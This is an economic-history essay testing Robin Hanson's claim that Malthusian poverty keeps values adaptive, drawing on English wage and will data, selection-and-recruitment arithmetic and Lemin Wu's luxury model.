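# Persistence of costly values in historical Malthusian societies

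## The claim that poverty keeps human values adaptive

For most of recorded history most people were poor, and a society that learned to grow more food usually ended up with more people rather than richer ones. Historians call such societies Malthusian, after the English economist Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), who described the pattern in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). Many of these societies still kept customs that seem to have taken a lot of food, labor or time. They fed monks and nuns who had no children, hauled stone for tombs, emptied their food stores for festivals, and left much of the year free of work.

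The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people in Malthusian societies hold mostly adaptive values, meaning values that help them leave descendants and hold their own against rivals. In his view, modern wealth has weakened the pressure to hold such values, and future competition will restore it. If he is right, monks and monuments need explaining. Perhaps they cost less than they seem to, brought some hidden return, or did not last.

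### How population keeps pace with food

The mechanism has two parts. First, land is more or less fixed, so each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before (diminishing returns to labour). Second, births and deaths depend on how much food there is per head. When there is more, people marry earlier, more of their children live, and fewer adults die in bad winters.

Suppose that doubling the workers on the same fields raises the harvest by only about two fifths, and that a better plough then raises every harvest by a fifth. Families eat better, and the population grows until it is 44 per cent larger and food per head is back where it started. Growth then stops, leaving the district more populous but no richer. The idea persists. The historian Bret Devereaux wrote in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) that commenters on his blog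 bring up the "Malthusian trap" particularly often when he discusses farming.

Subsistence income is the income at which births equal deaths, and it need not mean hunger. Late marriage or high mortality from disease raises this income. A family "near subsistence" may therefore have something to spare. Estimating how much requires wage records and parish registers.

### Hanson's argument

Hanson made his case in *This is the Dream Time*, a 2009 essay on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He writes that our hunting ancestors lived near subsistence for ages, in a vast and fragmented world with slow growth and little contact with strange cultures. They were ignorant of much and believed many false things, but he claims that these illusions "rarely made them much worse off" and that their behaviour was usually adaptive. He gives no evidence for this in the essay, although much of his argument depends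 on it.

He argues that wealth has changed this. Rich people have a buffer against their own mistakes and can live long, happy lives while acting on crazy beliefs. He also lists other causes: knowledge grows so fast that nothing seems impossible, professional storytellers persuade us far better than any campfire speaker could, and our instincts for showing off to one another, which once did little harm, misfire in a world that changes quickly. His main example is the fall in birth rates, since people now have far fewer children than their wealth would allow.

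The essay argues that income cannot keep growing indefinitely. Even if it doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, and the galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Meanwhile, some groups, such as the Hutterites (a communal Christian sect with large families), multiply much faster than their neighbours. The essay predicts that unless strong central controls stop them, such groups will outgrow the economy, income per head will fall back towards subsistence, and behaviour will become adaptive again.

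Hanson also expected spending on leisure and morals to rise and fall with people's fortunes. He reasoned that allies and a reputation last from good times into bad ones, while few physical goods do, so people evolved to put more into leisure, charity, medicine, patriotism and moral display when times are good. He would therefore expect a village to feast more in the decades after a plague, when land is plentiful. Feasting that did not decline as food per head fell would be harder for him to explain.

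Hanson compared us with foragers, but celibate clergy and great monuments belong mostly to farming societies, so they test a related claim that he developed in other writings. In posts from 2010, collected on a website as *Our Past*, he wrote that farming demanded behaviour that came unnaturally to foragers. He argued that gods who punished wrongdoing, the threat of ostracism and the fear of death made farmers behave this way, and that these pressures worked best on the poor. He added that ten thousand years is too short for anything like full adaptation. This is a sizeable concession, because it means some farming customs could be leftovers that selection had not yet removed.

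In 2024, just before the essay's fifteenth anniversary, Hanson revised it. He wrote that the subject of delusions had distracted him from a more important change, which was that the modern world had reduced both the variety of cultures and the selection pressure on them. He added that he had missed how much faster cultures now change from within, and had thought little about how painful it might be to restore the pressure. The revision shifts the emphasis from individual poverty to competition among whole cultures, and treats poverty as one of several sources of selection.

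The farming version later appeared in Overcoming Bias' *Our Big Oops*, which was in circulation by early 2025. Hanson writes that three hundred years ago, hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures faced war, famine and pandemics, and any that drifted away from adaptive behaviour "was quickly replaced by neighbors". This claim is much easier to check than anything in the 2009 essay.

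His own test is limited. For Overcoming Bias' *Staying Like Foragers* (2026), he asked three language models to list a hundred cultural changes in the West for each of four periods and to score each one as a move towards forager or farmer ways. Of the changes they could classify, 37 per cent were towards forager ways in 1400–1726, 59 and 65 per cent in the next two periods, and 89 per cent in the last century. The trend fits his idea that people revert to forager habits once they are rich, but the test classified ways of life and did not measure how many descendants people had.

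Hanson has since narrowed the claim. In Overcoming Bias' *our eight great contests*, he notes that empires rose and fell in cycles of roughly three hundred years, apparently often because their norms decayed from within, and he concludes that selection among groups was often not healthy inside big farmer empires. Many of the famous costly customs flourished in such empires, so a wasteful practice in Rome or China is weaker evidence against his 2026 claim than against his 2025 one. The 2026 claim also covers less of history.

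### The rats that gave up art

The starkest version of the argument comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) he imagines a few rats that land on an island full of food, where they eat, rest and make art. Each has a dozen young, and within a couple of generations there are ten thousand rats and not enough food. One sect then gives up art to spend more time scrounging. Slightly fewer of its members die in each generation, so its share grows until no rat makes art. Any sect that tries to revive art dies out. A sect that limits itself to two young per couple also dies out, because its more numerous neighbours overrun it. Alexander presents this as the theoretical limit of the trap and grants that real evolution is not quite so strict. Like Hanson, he thinks the present is a temporary age of spare resources.

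How fast the art disappears depends on how much it reduces the artists' number of surviving young, which the story doesn't specify. If the scroungers start as 1 per cent of the rats and leave 1 per cent more surviving young per generation than the artists do, they need about 920 generations to reach 99 per cent. With an advantage of 5 per cent they need about 190 generations, and with 10 per cent about 96. For humans, at 25 years to a generation, these come to roughly 23,000, 4,700 and 2,400 years. A custom that left its holders with 1 per cent fewer surviving children could therefore last longer than farming has existed without contradicting Alexander.

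The calculation also assumes that children take their tastes from their parents. If artists can win over the scroungers' children, art may last even though artists leave fewer descendants. This is recruitment, which means gaining new holders of a value from other people's children. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Nothing Human's commentary on Hanson, mentions monasteries as the standard historical way to preserve something through a dark age, and a celibate monastery gets all its members through recruitment.

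Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, replied to Alexander in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) that the world would look far bleaker if the argument were right. He argued that people valued many things even before the escape from the Malthusian trap, that people in most such traps still usually have lives outside work, and that foragers never fully died out. In a sequel, *Perfect Competition*, he accepts as mathematics that every value that does not help one to compete disappears under perfect competition. He concludes that competition must be imperfect, since value remains.

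He also suggests why. When people are so poor that they can pursue only short-term gain, they neglect raising children, upkeep and defending norms. They use up the resources they need for the future, and the next shock destroys the social order. To last, a society needs enough surplus to raise a new generation and get through bad years.

Mowshowitz's historical evidence is thin, since he cites no wages or working hours. The existence of pleasant things also doesn't show that anyone had fewer descendants because of them. A rat that sings after dark gives up nothing if it could not have found food then anyway. And if spare grain and spare time get a society through a famine, they are adaptive, and Hanson can cite them as support for his view.

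Other replies suggest ways the rats could keep their art. The blog Nintil points out that they might agree to limit consumption and punish cheats, or divide the island into private plots, where an owner could limit the population of his own plot as long as the others respected his rights. *Moloch and multi-level selection* adds that competition happens at several levels at once. In its invented example, selfish Spartans cannot agree on a battle plan and lose to public-spirited Athenians, who then go a thousand years without selection for fighters and lose to the Macedonians. So selection between groups can favour a habit that selection within each group works against, and a rat chorus that kept the sect together in a fight would not have been a luxury.

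### Two claims and a test

Writers on both sides tend to conflate two claims. The budget claim is that poor people have nothing left over to spend on art, gods or idleness. The replacement claim is that people who hold costly values lose out over time to those who do not, whether or not they can afford those values. Hanson's remarks on the buffer that wealth provides concern the budget claim, and his example of peasant cultures giving way to their neighbours concerns the replacement claim.

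The budget claim and the replacement claim can each hold without the other. A village might hold its festival every year for five centuries, contrary to the budget claim, and then lose its land to neighbours who used the same amount of grain to raise more children or arm themselves. Conversely, families too poor for any luxury may forbid widows to remarry. This rule uses no grain but reduces births, and it may persist for a very long time. Economists have modelled the budget claim by having people divide their income between food and luxuries. Wages and working hours bear on that claim, but testing the replacement claim requires knowing who had the children and who took the land.

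A practice counts against Hanson's argument, then, only if it meets four conditions.

1. It was costly on balance. The food, labour, time or fertility that it used up outweighed whatever it brought back in allies, order or defence.
2. It lasted. On the arithmetic above, selection within a society may need thousands of years to remove a cheap custom, so a fashion of two or three generations proves little.
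3. People near subsistence paid for it. A bishop's dinner does not qualify unless the cost came out of the peasants' food or their families.
4. Its holders faced rivals who did without it.

Hanson's replacement claim depends on the presence of rivals. Robert Edgerton, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, used the Tasmanians as a prominent example in his book *Sick Societies* (1992). *Robert Edgerton's 'Sick Societies' (1992) Revisited* (Bertonneau, 2009) recounts that they had lived without outside contact for ten to twelve thousand years when Europeans met them in the eighteenth century. They then numbered about 4,000 and had, in Edgerton's judgement, the simplest technology ever reported for a human society, although their kin on the Australian mainland had a much richer set of tools. Even if Edgerton is right that their way of life served them badly, they had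 no neighbours who could replace them, so the case is consistent with Hanson's account but cannot test the replacement claim.

### Why lasting is not proof

The requirement that a practice be costly on balance raises a logical problem. The evolutionary biologists Heather Heying and Bret Weinstein propose in *A Hunter-Gatherer's Guide to the 21st Century* that any expensive and long-lasting cultural trait "should be presumed to be adaptive". The economist Arnold Kling, who quotes the rule in *Sermons from Evolutionary Biologists*, compares it to Chesterton's fence, the principle that one should not remove a fence before finding out why it was put up. The rule is reasonable as a starting assumption.

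If we treat as a finding the rule that expensive, long-lasting customs are adaptive, we cannot answer whether costly values persisted. Customs would be judged adaptive or maladaptive solely by whether they survived, so none could be both costly on balance and long-lasting. Kling shows that Heying and Weinstein, who proposed the rule, barely follow it themselves. Markets are expensive and very old, yet almost every mention of them in their book is hostile.

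Hanson faces the same difficulty. In *Culture-Oriented History*, on Overcoming Bias, he defines adaptive patterns as those more likely to win out over rivals, and admits that predicting the winners seems really hard. He proposes the easier task of asking why a pattern spread. War, famine, disease and differences in fertility select directly, so patterns that spread through them are probably adaptive. Spread by copying people of high status is a less reliable sign. He regards the outcomes of great conflicts, such as the Second World War, as close to random. His approach helps because historians can sometimes find out whether a custom spread through larger families or because a king converted.

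Edgerton starts from the opposite presumption. He did not deny that people often adapt well, but he wrote that nobody had ever shown that all or even most human customs have adaptive value, and that scholars kept assuming it. His counterexamples, as Kirkus Reviews listed them in 1992, include food taboos that lead to poor diets, religious beliefs that cause fear, and initiation rites that set people against each other.

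He gave three definitions of maladaptation, and two of them make the argument circular again. Under these two, a culture is maladaptive when its beliefs cause it to die out, or when its members' discontent threatens its survival, so one learns which beliefs were harmful mainly by watching societies collapse. The third covers practices that damage health so badly that people cannot meet their own needs, which a researcher can measure while the society still exists. But Hanson's claim is about descendants, and a custom may make people ill and miserable and still leave them with more surviving children than their neighbours. A critic therefore has to measure how much a custom reduces the number of descendants, or the food and labour available to raise them.

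## Wages, wills and parish registers: how tight the limits were

Wage series and population counts give some idea of how much food ordinary people had to spare and how quickly population growth used it up. Wills and parish registers help establish who left children. England has the longest runs of both kinds of records, so the argument relies mostly on English figures, although the English married later than most peoples and were richer than many.

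### Extra food and extra people

*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) is the widest test of Malthus's idea, comparing countries across most of the world in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. If the theory holds, countries with better land or techniques should have had denser populations than others but roughly the same income per head. Nobody can measure technique well that far back, so Ashraf and Galor mainly used the number of years since a country's inhabitants took up farming, reasoning that early farmers had longer to acquire writing, metals and draught animals. Because some hidden factor might have produced both early farming and dense settlement, they also checked the population density result using the number of wild plant and animal species fit for domestication that each region happened to have in prehistory.

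The results fit the Malthusian theory well. Among the 31 countries with income estimates for 1500, a one per cent longer history of farming was associated with 1.34 per cent more people per square kilometre but only 0.16 per cent more income per head. One per cent better land quality was associated with 0.58 per cent more people per square kilometre and 0.04 per cent more income per head. Neither income effect was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the results for the years 1000 and 1 had the same pattern.

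The population result is stronger than the income result, since Ashraf and Galor had density figures for 147 countries in 1500 but income figures for only 26 to 31. The margin of error around that 0.16 extends to about 0.4, so a modest lasting gain in income would not contradict their data. The income figures all come from the economic historian Angus Maddison and are partly guesswork. Ashraf and Galor worried that Maddison might have filled gaps by assuming that everyone was equally poor, which would make the test circular. They reran it with less weight on countries that shared an identical figure, and the effects stayed small. Gregory Clark, an economic historian at the University of California, Davis, makes nearly the opposite objection in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*. He argues that Maddison assumed better technology must have made people richer, and so estimated that western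 European incomes more than doubled between the year 1 and 1820. If Clark is right, Ashraf and Galor's conclusion is more reliable than Maddison's figures.

Their comparison shows where countries ended up but gives little evidence of how long they took to get there. That time matters a great deal for the budget claim, because a village can spend a windfall on feasts until there are extra children to feed with it.

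Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated how fast productivity grew in England from 1250 to 1870. Plague roughly halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and the real wages of building labourers rose steeply. Then the population recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. The three economists infer from this that English productivity did not grow before 1600, and that it grew by about 2 per cent a decade over the next two centuries.

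The Malthusian pull was real but slow. Doubling people's real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. Economists usually express such speeds as a half-life, which here is the time a population needs to recover half of its losses from a plague. Bouscasse and colleagues put it at 354 years if labourers always worked the same number of days, with a margin of error wide enough to include no response at all. The half-life falls to 116 years if labourers worked far fewer days after the Black Death, as some recent estimates suggest. Earlier studies of England had produced half-lives of 107 and 431 years.

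They offer two possible reasons for the weak population response. Births and deaths may not have been very sensitive to modest changes in income, or parents may have spent extra income on providing better for their children rather than having more. Either way, steady productivity growth could keep wages up for a long time. On their faster estimate of the population response, growth of 3 per cent a decade would eventually keep wages at twice the level of a society without growth, and 6 per cent would keep them at four times that level. They think this can account for the long periods of flourishing that historians find in Song China, the Islamic golden age and the Dutch Republic.

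Such long half-lives weaken the budget claim in its simple form. A windfall with a half-life of 116 years outlasts four generations, and one with a half-life of 354 years lasts about as long as many dynasties. The replacement claim is less affected, since people who spend a windfall on feasts can still leave fewer descendants than people who spend it on children.

### Why subsistence was not starvation

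In Clark's model of the Malthusian economy, the birth rate rises with income and the death rate falls with it. The two rates are equal at the subsistence income. Farming technique determines how many people can live at that income, but not the income itself.

Any custom that reduces births at a given income therefore raises the income at which births equal deaths, as late marriage did in England. In a population of constant size, life expectancy at birth is one divided by the birth rate, so 50 births a year per thousand people imply a life expectancy of 20 years, and 30 births imply 33 years. The highest birth rates on record are between 50 and 60 per thousand, and England's sometimes fell below 30. The English therefore ate better and lived longer than they would have if they had married at sixteen.

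In Ashraf and Galor's model, income per person settles at the cost of raising a child divided by the share of income that parents devote to children. If parents devote a quarter of their income to children instead of a third, income per person ends up a third higher and the population is smaller.

A village that forbids widows to remarry, or sends some of its daughters to a convent, has fewer births but more food per person. Such customs therefore look costly by Hanson's measure, the number of descendants, but beneficial for living standards.

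Clark compares two times when the English population was stable, so income was by definition at subsistence. An unskilled farm labourer earned the equivalent of about eighteen pounds of wheat a day in 1400 and about nine in 1650. Both wages were well above the two pounds a day, or 2,400 calories, that would keep a man alive and fit for work.

The labourer of 1650 had less to spare than the comparison suggests, because he also had a family to feed. Nine pounds of wheat hold about 10,800 calories, and a couple with three children might need 10,000 a day, which left little for rent, fuel, clothes or days without work. He got by because his wife and children also earned and because barley and oats cost less than wheat. A labourer in 1400 had twice as much to live on. Subsistence in England thus ranged from meagre to comfortable within 250 years, and the population was equally Malthusian at both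 levels.

In a 2025 post on ACOUP, Bret Devereaux objects to readers who use Malthus to dismiss all differences between societies. When he argues that Roman rule left ordinary people better off than Spartan rule did, somebody replies that a better society would only have filled up with more people who were just as miserable. Devereaux accepts that this follows from Malthus's premises, but only in the very long run. Pre-industrial populations grew slowly, and a plague, an invasion or a new technique usually arrived before they reached the Malthusian limit. He argues that states and economic systems last for centuries, and that some of the "headroom" that a good technique or a mild government creates can last that long too.

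The English half-lives support him on this, but his argument from world population is weaker. He takes the more or less continuous rise in population since the beginning of farming as a sign that people kept finding headroom faster than they used it up. But population would also rise if technique improved slowly and every gain went to feeding more people, with nobody eating any better.

Devereaux's other objection is that many comforts have little to do with births and deaths. Two families may each eat 3,000 calories per person, one of them under a terracotta roof with good pottery and water from an aqueduct, the other in a thatched hut with no pots at all. In a simple Malthusian analysis, the two are equally well off. In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run* (2022), the historian Ian Morris traces this distinction to Malthus, quoting a passage that separates food from "wrought commodities",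 whose raw materials are plentiful and whose supply grows with demand. Judging from skeletons, Morris thinks that diets and health in 1500 were typically no better than in 4000 BCE. From excavated houses and their contents, he estimates that prosperity in manufactured goods roughly tripled over the same period.

Morris presents this tripling as a refutation of Clark, who has written that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person of 100,000 BC. They disagree less than it sounds, because Clark measures living standards mainly by what wages would buy, which was mostly food, and the two nearly agree about food. The tripling is Morris's own estimate from uneven archaeological remains. If it is even roughly right, though, poor farmers acquired more and more things that did not feed them, and population growth did not take those things away. Whether the potters' labour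 could have supported more children instead depends on how much an extra worker added to the harvest.

### Who held the surplus

Income above subsistence usually went to the powerful, which average income doesn't show. Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson (2011), in *Pre-Industrial Inequality*, estimated the share they took in 28 societies, from the Roman Empire in 14 CE to British India in 1947.

Inequality has a maximum because rulers can't take so much that the people who feed them die. Suppose a country has a hundred people who each need 10 units to stay alive, and it produces 1,050. If 99 of them get the bare minimum, the hundredth can have at most 60, and the Gini coefficient (an index of inequality from 0 to 100) can't exceed 4.7. If output rises to 2,000, the hundredth person can take 1,010, which raises the maximum to 49.5. For a very small elite, the maximum as a fraction of one is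 (α − 1)/α, where α is average income divided by the bare minimum. This is also the share of total income left after everyone has enough to live on. Milanovic and colleagues divide the actual Gini coefficient by this maximum and call the result the inequality extraction ratio.

In a society with only lords and peasants, the ratio equals the share of the surplus that the lords take. Real societies also had merchants, craftsmen and prosperous farmers, so the ratio is only a rough guide to that share.

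The average ratio across the 28 societies was 77 per cent. The modern countries on the same territories average 44 per cent, even though their Gini coefficients are only slightly lower. The Roman Empire and England in 1290 both had an average income about 2.1 times the bare minimum, with ratios of 75 and 69 per cent respectively. If the England of 1290 is treated as a society of lords and peasants, the ordinary person had about a third more than the bare minimum, while an equal division would have given more than double. The English ratio fell to 57 per cent in 1688 and 55 per cent in 1759, while average income nearly tripled, and then rose to 61 per cent by 1801.

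These figures are based on rough data. For 18 of the societies, Milanovic and colleagues relied on social tables, which list classes with their estimated numbers and average incomes. The table for China in 1880 has only three classes. They set the bare minimum at 300 dollars a year in 1990 prices for every society, from Java to Holland. Two ratios exceed 100 per cent, Moghul India at 113 and New Spain at 106, which they attribute either to measurement error or to regimes so harsh that some people lived for a time on less than they needed. An error of a few points would not change the general finding that elites took most of what they could.

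Much of the food that supported temples and choirs had already left the peasants' hands as rent, tax or tithe, so whether the lord then spent it on a chapel or on falcons made no difference to the number of children in the village. The levy itself did make a difference. Once births and deaths have adjusted, a heavier levy leaves a Malthusian society with fewer peasants at much the same income, so a neighbouring realm with lower levies would have more people on the same land. A ruler who spent his rents on soldiers might still have beaten that neighbour, so the cost of a monument depends on what the ruler would otherwise have bought.

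### Who left descendants

Malthus's argument implies that richer families within a society should leave more children. Clark and Hamilton tested this with English wills in *Survival of the Richest* (2006) and found that the richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. Clark set out the evidence at greater length in *Malthus and Darwin*, using a sample of 2,731 wills made between 1580 and 1640. Men who left under £25 typically had fewer than two surviving children, while those who left £1,000 or more had over four.

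Poor men may have left children out of their wills when they had nothing to give them. Clark checked for this by comparing the numbers of sons and daughters, since fathers were much more likely to omit daughters. He expected 1.03 sons for every daughter and counted 1.04, so few children of either sex can be missing. Clark and Hamilton also found signs of the same pattern back to 1250, using royal inquiries into the heirs of men who held land directly from the king. When the population was stable or growing, these tenants had about 1.8 surviving sons each, nearly double the national average.

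England's economy offered few new places at the top, so most of these extra children had to move down the social scale. Large landowners' sons became smallholders, and craftsmen's sons became labourers. They took with them whatever habits their rich parents had taught them.

Wills show how rich a man was but can't establish which habits he had, since money can come from thrift, luck or a good marriage. Clark concedes that if economic success came from luck or from traits that parents do not pass on, the survival of the richest would have had no lasting effect on what the population was like. He has two pieces of evidence that parents did pass something on. Rich men's children had about 50 per cent more children than poor men's children did, compared with the nearly 100 per cent more expected if they had fully inherited the advantage. And in 72 pairs of wills from fathers and sons, richer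 fathers tended to have richer sons. But the sons also inherited land and cash, so neither finding separates the effect of a family's values from that of its property.

The wills do contain direct evidence about one value, charity, because money left to the poor came out of the heirs' share. Clark found that such gifts typically came to less than half a per cent of the estate, in a region that sent many Puritans to New England. McGranahan (1998), in *Charity and the Bequest Motive*, used similar gifts in the wills of 1,357 people who died in Suffolk from the 1620s on to study why people gave. Bequests are poor evidence of the alms and tithes a man paid over his lifetime, but in the wills, at least, charity was widespread and cost the heirs very little.

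Clark's figures on dukes and their families come closer to showing a value, martial honour, that did serious harm to the people who held it. Between 1330 and 1479 about a quarter of deaths in this group were violent, and a duke's son who reached 20 could expect to live another 22 years, compared with about 30 for a tenant on a medieval manor. From 1480 to 1679 the group barely replaced itself, while rich commoners were multiplying. War can't be the whole explanation, because the group did worst between 1680 and 1729, when it fell a fifth short of replacing itself and only 7 per cent of deaths were violent. The Crown kept the rank filled by creating new dukes.

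*Decessit sine prole* ("died without issue"), a 2017 paper by de la Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf, challenges the whole pattern by counting people whom studies of heirs tend to miss. It uses families that demographers had pieced together from parish registers, and allows for people who never married and couples who never had a child. Merchants, professionals and gentry married less often than other people, and more of their marriages were childless. Once these people are counted, the poor left more descendants than the rich, and the middle ranks left the most.

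Part of the disagreement comes from how each side ranks people. De la Croix and colleagues had to rank families by occupation, and Clark reports that in his wills wealth predicted the number of children much better than social rank did. The word "carpenter" covered both hired men with no property and employers who built houses to let. Ranking by occupation would therefore blur a real effect of wealth, but it would not make large numbers of gentlemen appear unmarried. If the upper ranks really left many sons and daughters single, they kept a custom that reduced their own numbers without hunger forcing them to. As with monks' families, the question is whether the married brother's children made up the loss.

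Counting children may be the wrong way to measure a custom's cost. Galor and Klemp (2014), in *The Biocultural Origins of Human Capital Formation*, used genealogies of nearly half a million people in Quebec to follow early settlers' descendants over four generations. They estimated each couple's fecundity, or physical capacity to have children, from the time between the wedding and the first birth. The most fecund couples had the most children, but couples with fecundity somewhat below the median had the most descendants in later generations, because each child in a large family fared worse.

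A count of descendants after one generation will therefore overstate the reproductive loss from customs that delay or space out births, and may even show a loss where there was a long-run gain. However, Galor and Klemp measured a physical trait, not beliefs. Quebec's settlers also had abundant land, unlike European peasants. For families short of land, restraint could have brought a larger benefit, because they had less to divide among their children, or a smaller one, because more children died and parents needed more births to make up for the losses.

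### How fast selection works

These figures can be used to estimate roughly how much spending on a luxury reduces a household's descendants. Suppose some households in a village spend a tenth of their income on feasts, and their births and deaths respond to the loss as England's did to changes in real income. The range that Bouscasse and colleagues estimate implies that these households would leave between 0.8 and 2.4 per cent fewer descendants each generation. The wills suggest a similar effect. Men with at least forty times the wealth left a little over twice as many children, which works out at about 2 per cent fewer children for a tenth less wealth.

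Both numbers are crude. Incomes differed less than wealth did, so the true effect of income was probably larger than the estimate from wills. National averages also hide the effects of famines, when a tenth of a family's grain could determine whether the youngest child lived. So a loss of 5 per cent per generation is a reasonable figure for a burdensome custom, and perhaps a high one.

Suppose that half the population holds such a custom and that children always copy their parents. The ratio of holders to non-holders then shrinks by 5 per cent each generation. Holders make up 1 per cent of the population when the ratio reaches 1/99, which takes about 90 generations, or some 2,200 years.

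Children do not always copy their parents, and recruiting outsiders changes both the holders' eventual share of the population and how fast they reach it. Let *p* be the holders' share, *s* the fraction by which the custom lowers their reproduction, and *r* the share of outsiders who join in each generation. Selection removes roughly *s* × *p* × (1 − *p*) from the holders' share, and recruitment adds *r* × (1 − *p*). The two balance when *p* = *r*/*s*. If 1 per cent of outsiders join each generation and the custom lowers reproduction by 5 per cent, the holders settle at 20 per cent of the population and stay there for as long as the two rates last. Starting from half the population, they would need about 53 generations to fall to a quarter.

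| Fewer surviving children per generation | Time to fall from 50% to 1% with no recruits | Long-run share if 1% of outsiders join each generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 457 generations (11,400 years) | rises slowly towards everyone |
| 5% | 90 generations (2,200 years) | 20% |
| 10% | 44 generations (1,100 years) | 10% |
| 50% | 7 generations (170 years) | 2% |
| 100% | 1 generation | 1% |

The last row describes people who have no children. They would disappear in a generation without recruits, but with recruits they can indefinitely hold a share of the population equal to the share of outsiders who join them. The calculation assumes that nobody gives up a custom. If 5 per cent of the holders' children gave up the 5 per cent custom in each generation, its long-run share would drop from 20 per cent to about 10.

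London shows how recruitment can sustain a way of life, if not exactly a value. In Clark's sample, men who made their wills in London left 1.96 surviving children each, fewer than the 2.07 needed to replace themselves, while men in the countryside left 2.92. Londoners had about a third fewer surviving children than rural men, a large disadvantage by any standard in the table. Yet London grew. Around 1600, about one English person in twenty lived there, and by the formula the city needed to attract only about one outsider in sixty each generation to keep that share. Any custom that spread mainly among city people could persist in the same way, by recruiting people born elsewhere.

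A more elaborate model in Cohen (2021), *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation*, supports the result. In it, some people bear a cost to help others, and people can acquire the habit from outside their family as well as from their parents. Under some conditions, helpers and non-helpers coexist permanently, which could not happen if the habit passed only from parent to child at a steady loss. When they coexist, helpers tend over time to mix less with the people who learn from them, so helping becomes rarer and the population's average fitness falls. A costly value can therefore persist through changes in recruitment without benefiting the group, and selection can lead to a stable mixture in which everyone does somewhat worse.

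These calculations concern people competing within one society. A people that loses its land to invaders can lose its customs in a decade, so the table can't be used to estimate how quickly neighbours might replace a culture.

Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, combine the same ingredients in a theory of why cultures differ. In their theory, people inherit values from their parents, adapt them and borrow from others, while selection favours traits that raise fitness. Migration and social upheaval leave people with values that suited their ancestors' surroundings better than their own. They predict that peoples whose ancestors lived in more different environments will differ more in culture, and that descendants of more diverse populations will remain more diverse even after adapting to a common environment. They find support for this in folklore, music and surveys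 of attitudes. Their theory allows inherited values to outlast the conditions that produced them, much as Hanson did when he wrote that ten thousand years was too short for farmers to adapt fully. But their predictions concern how far cultures differ, and a difference in songs or attitudes need not reduce the number of children anyone has. Estimating *s* and *r* for a particular custom requires knowing who its holders' parents were and how many nephews and nieces the holders left.

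## Models of luxury in a Malthusian economy

A household that spends a tenth of its income on feasts has fewer surviving children than neighbours who spend the same money on food. If every household feasts, none is at a disadvantage, but the population is smaller. Economists have modelled this case by assuming that people want two kinds of goods, only one of which affects births and deaths. In such models, people can be short of food and still buy luxuries for centuries. The models differ on whether competition from rivals eventually ends this spending.

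### Bread and flowers

Lemin Wu's *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?* (2015) calls the two kinds of goods subsistence and luxury, with bread and flowers as examples. The difference is one of degree. One good is more luxurious than another if it adds more to people's satisfaction relative to what it adds to population growth, so beef is a luxury compared with potatoes and a subsistence good compared with diamonds.

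Most Malthusian models have only one good. In *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, Clark counts religious ceremonies, barbers and servants as part of living standards, but notes that food, shelter and clothing made up most consumption before 1800. In a one-good model, anything people enjoy also increases the population. Wu thinks this is wrong, because much of what people want does nothing for the population as a whole. Flowers may help a suitor win a wife, but another man then goes without one. He compares luxuries to the peacock's tail, which helps its owner mate but leaves the species with less to eat.

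This differs from Alexander's island of rats, where a rat that gave up art had more surviving young. A suitor who gives up flowers may have more to eat but fail to find a wife, so selection within a society might never remove the custom. Any pressure against it would then have to come from other societies.

Wu has some direct evidence for the split. Using English records from the three centuries before 1800, he related births and deaths to the amount of each kind of produce that a wage would buy. Population growth rose when barley and oats became more affordable, and these two grains explained nearly all the effect of wages on births and deaths, although they made up only about a tenth of the economy. The rest, including beef, cotton, candles and even wheat, had little effect. The test is useful here because it identifies luxuries by their effect on births and deaths, without relying on which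 customs survived. It covers only things with a market price, so it can't measure the effect of a pilgrimage or a holiday.

### Paying in population

Wu's model country has *H* identical people on *L* units of land. Each person eats *x* units of food and enjoys *y* units of luxury, and gets a satisfaction *U* from them:

*U* = *x*¹⁻ᵝ *y*ᵝ

The number β, between 0 and 1, measures how much people want luxury compared with food. It also turns out to be the share of the country's land and labour that goes into making luxuries. *A* stands for the quality of technique in producing food and *B* for its quality in producing luxuries. The number γ, which is less than 1, expresses diminishing returns: when γ is 0.5, four times as many workers on the same land produce only twice as much. Food and luxury per head are then

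*x* = *A*(1 − β)(*L*/*H*)¹⁻ᵞ and *y* = *B*β(*L*/*H*)¹⁻ᵞ

Population grows at the rate δ(ln *x* − ln *x̄*), which does not depend directly on luxury. Here *x* is food per head, *x̄* is the level of *x* at which births equal deaths, and δ measures how strongly births and deaths respond to food.

Changes in population bring food per head back to *x̄* in the usual Malthusian way. Once food per head is fixed, so is land per head, and luxury per head must be *x̄* × (*B*/*A*) × β/(1 − β). Putting both amounts into the formula for satisfaction gives

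*U* = *x̄*(*B*/*A*)ᵝ(β/(1 − β))ᵝ

Long-run living standards depend on the ratio of *B* to *A*, the taste for luxury, and *x̄*. The amount of land doesn't affect them, and neither does any improvement that helps farmers and craftsmen equally. Better farming alone eventually leaves people with the same food and fewer luxuries. Wu uses this to explain why early farmers had less leisure than the foragers before them.

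Under his "free luxury" theorem, if a country is in a stable equilibrium and its people come to want more luxury, living standards are always higher in the new equilibrium. The theorem also holds when comparing two societies, provided that food is not a Giffen good (one that people buy more of when its price rises).

Suppose that *A* equals *B*, γ is 0.5, and a country could feed 10,000 people if everyone produced only food. In the table, one unit of food is the amount that keeps the population constant.

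| Share of land and labour used for luxury (β) | Food per head | Luxury per head | Population | Total luxury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 | 8,100 | 900 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 | 6,400 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

When the share devoted to luxury rises from 0.1 to 0.2, food per head is unchanged in the end, luxury per head more than doubles, and the population falls by about 21 per cent. Wu calls luxury "socially free" because everyone in the smaller population has more of it. The losers are the people who die early or are never born.

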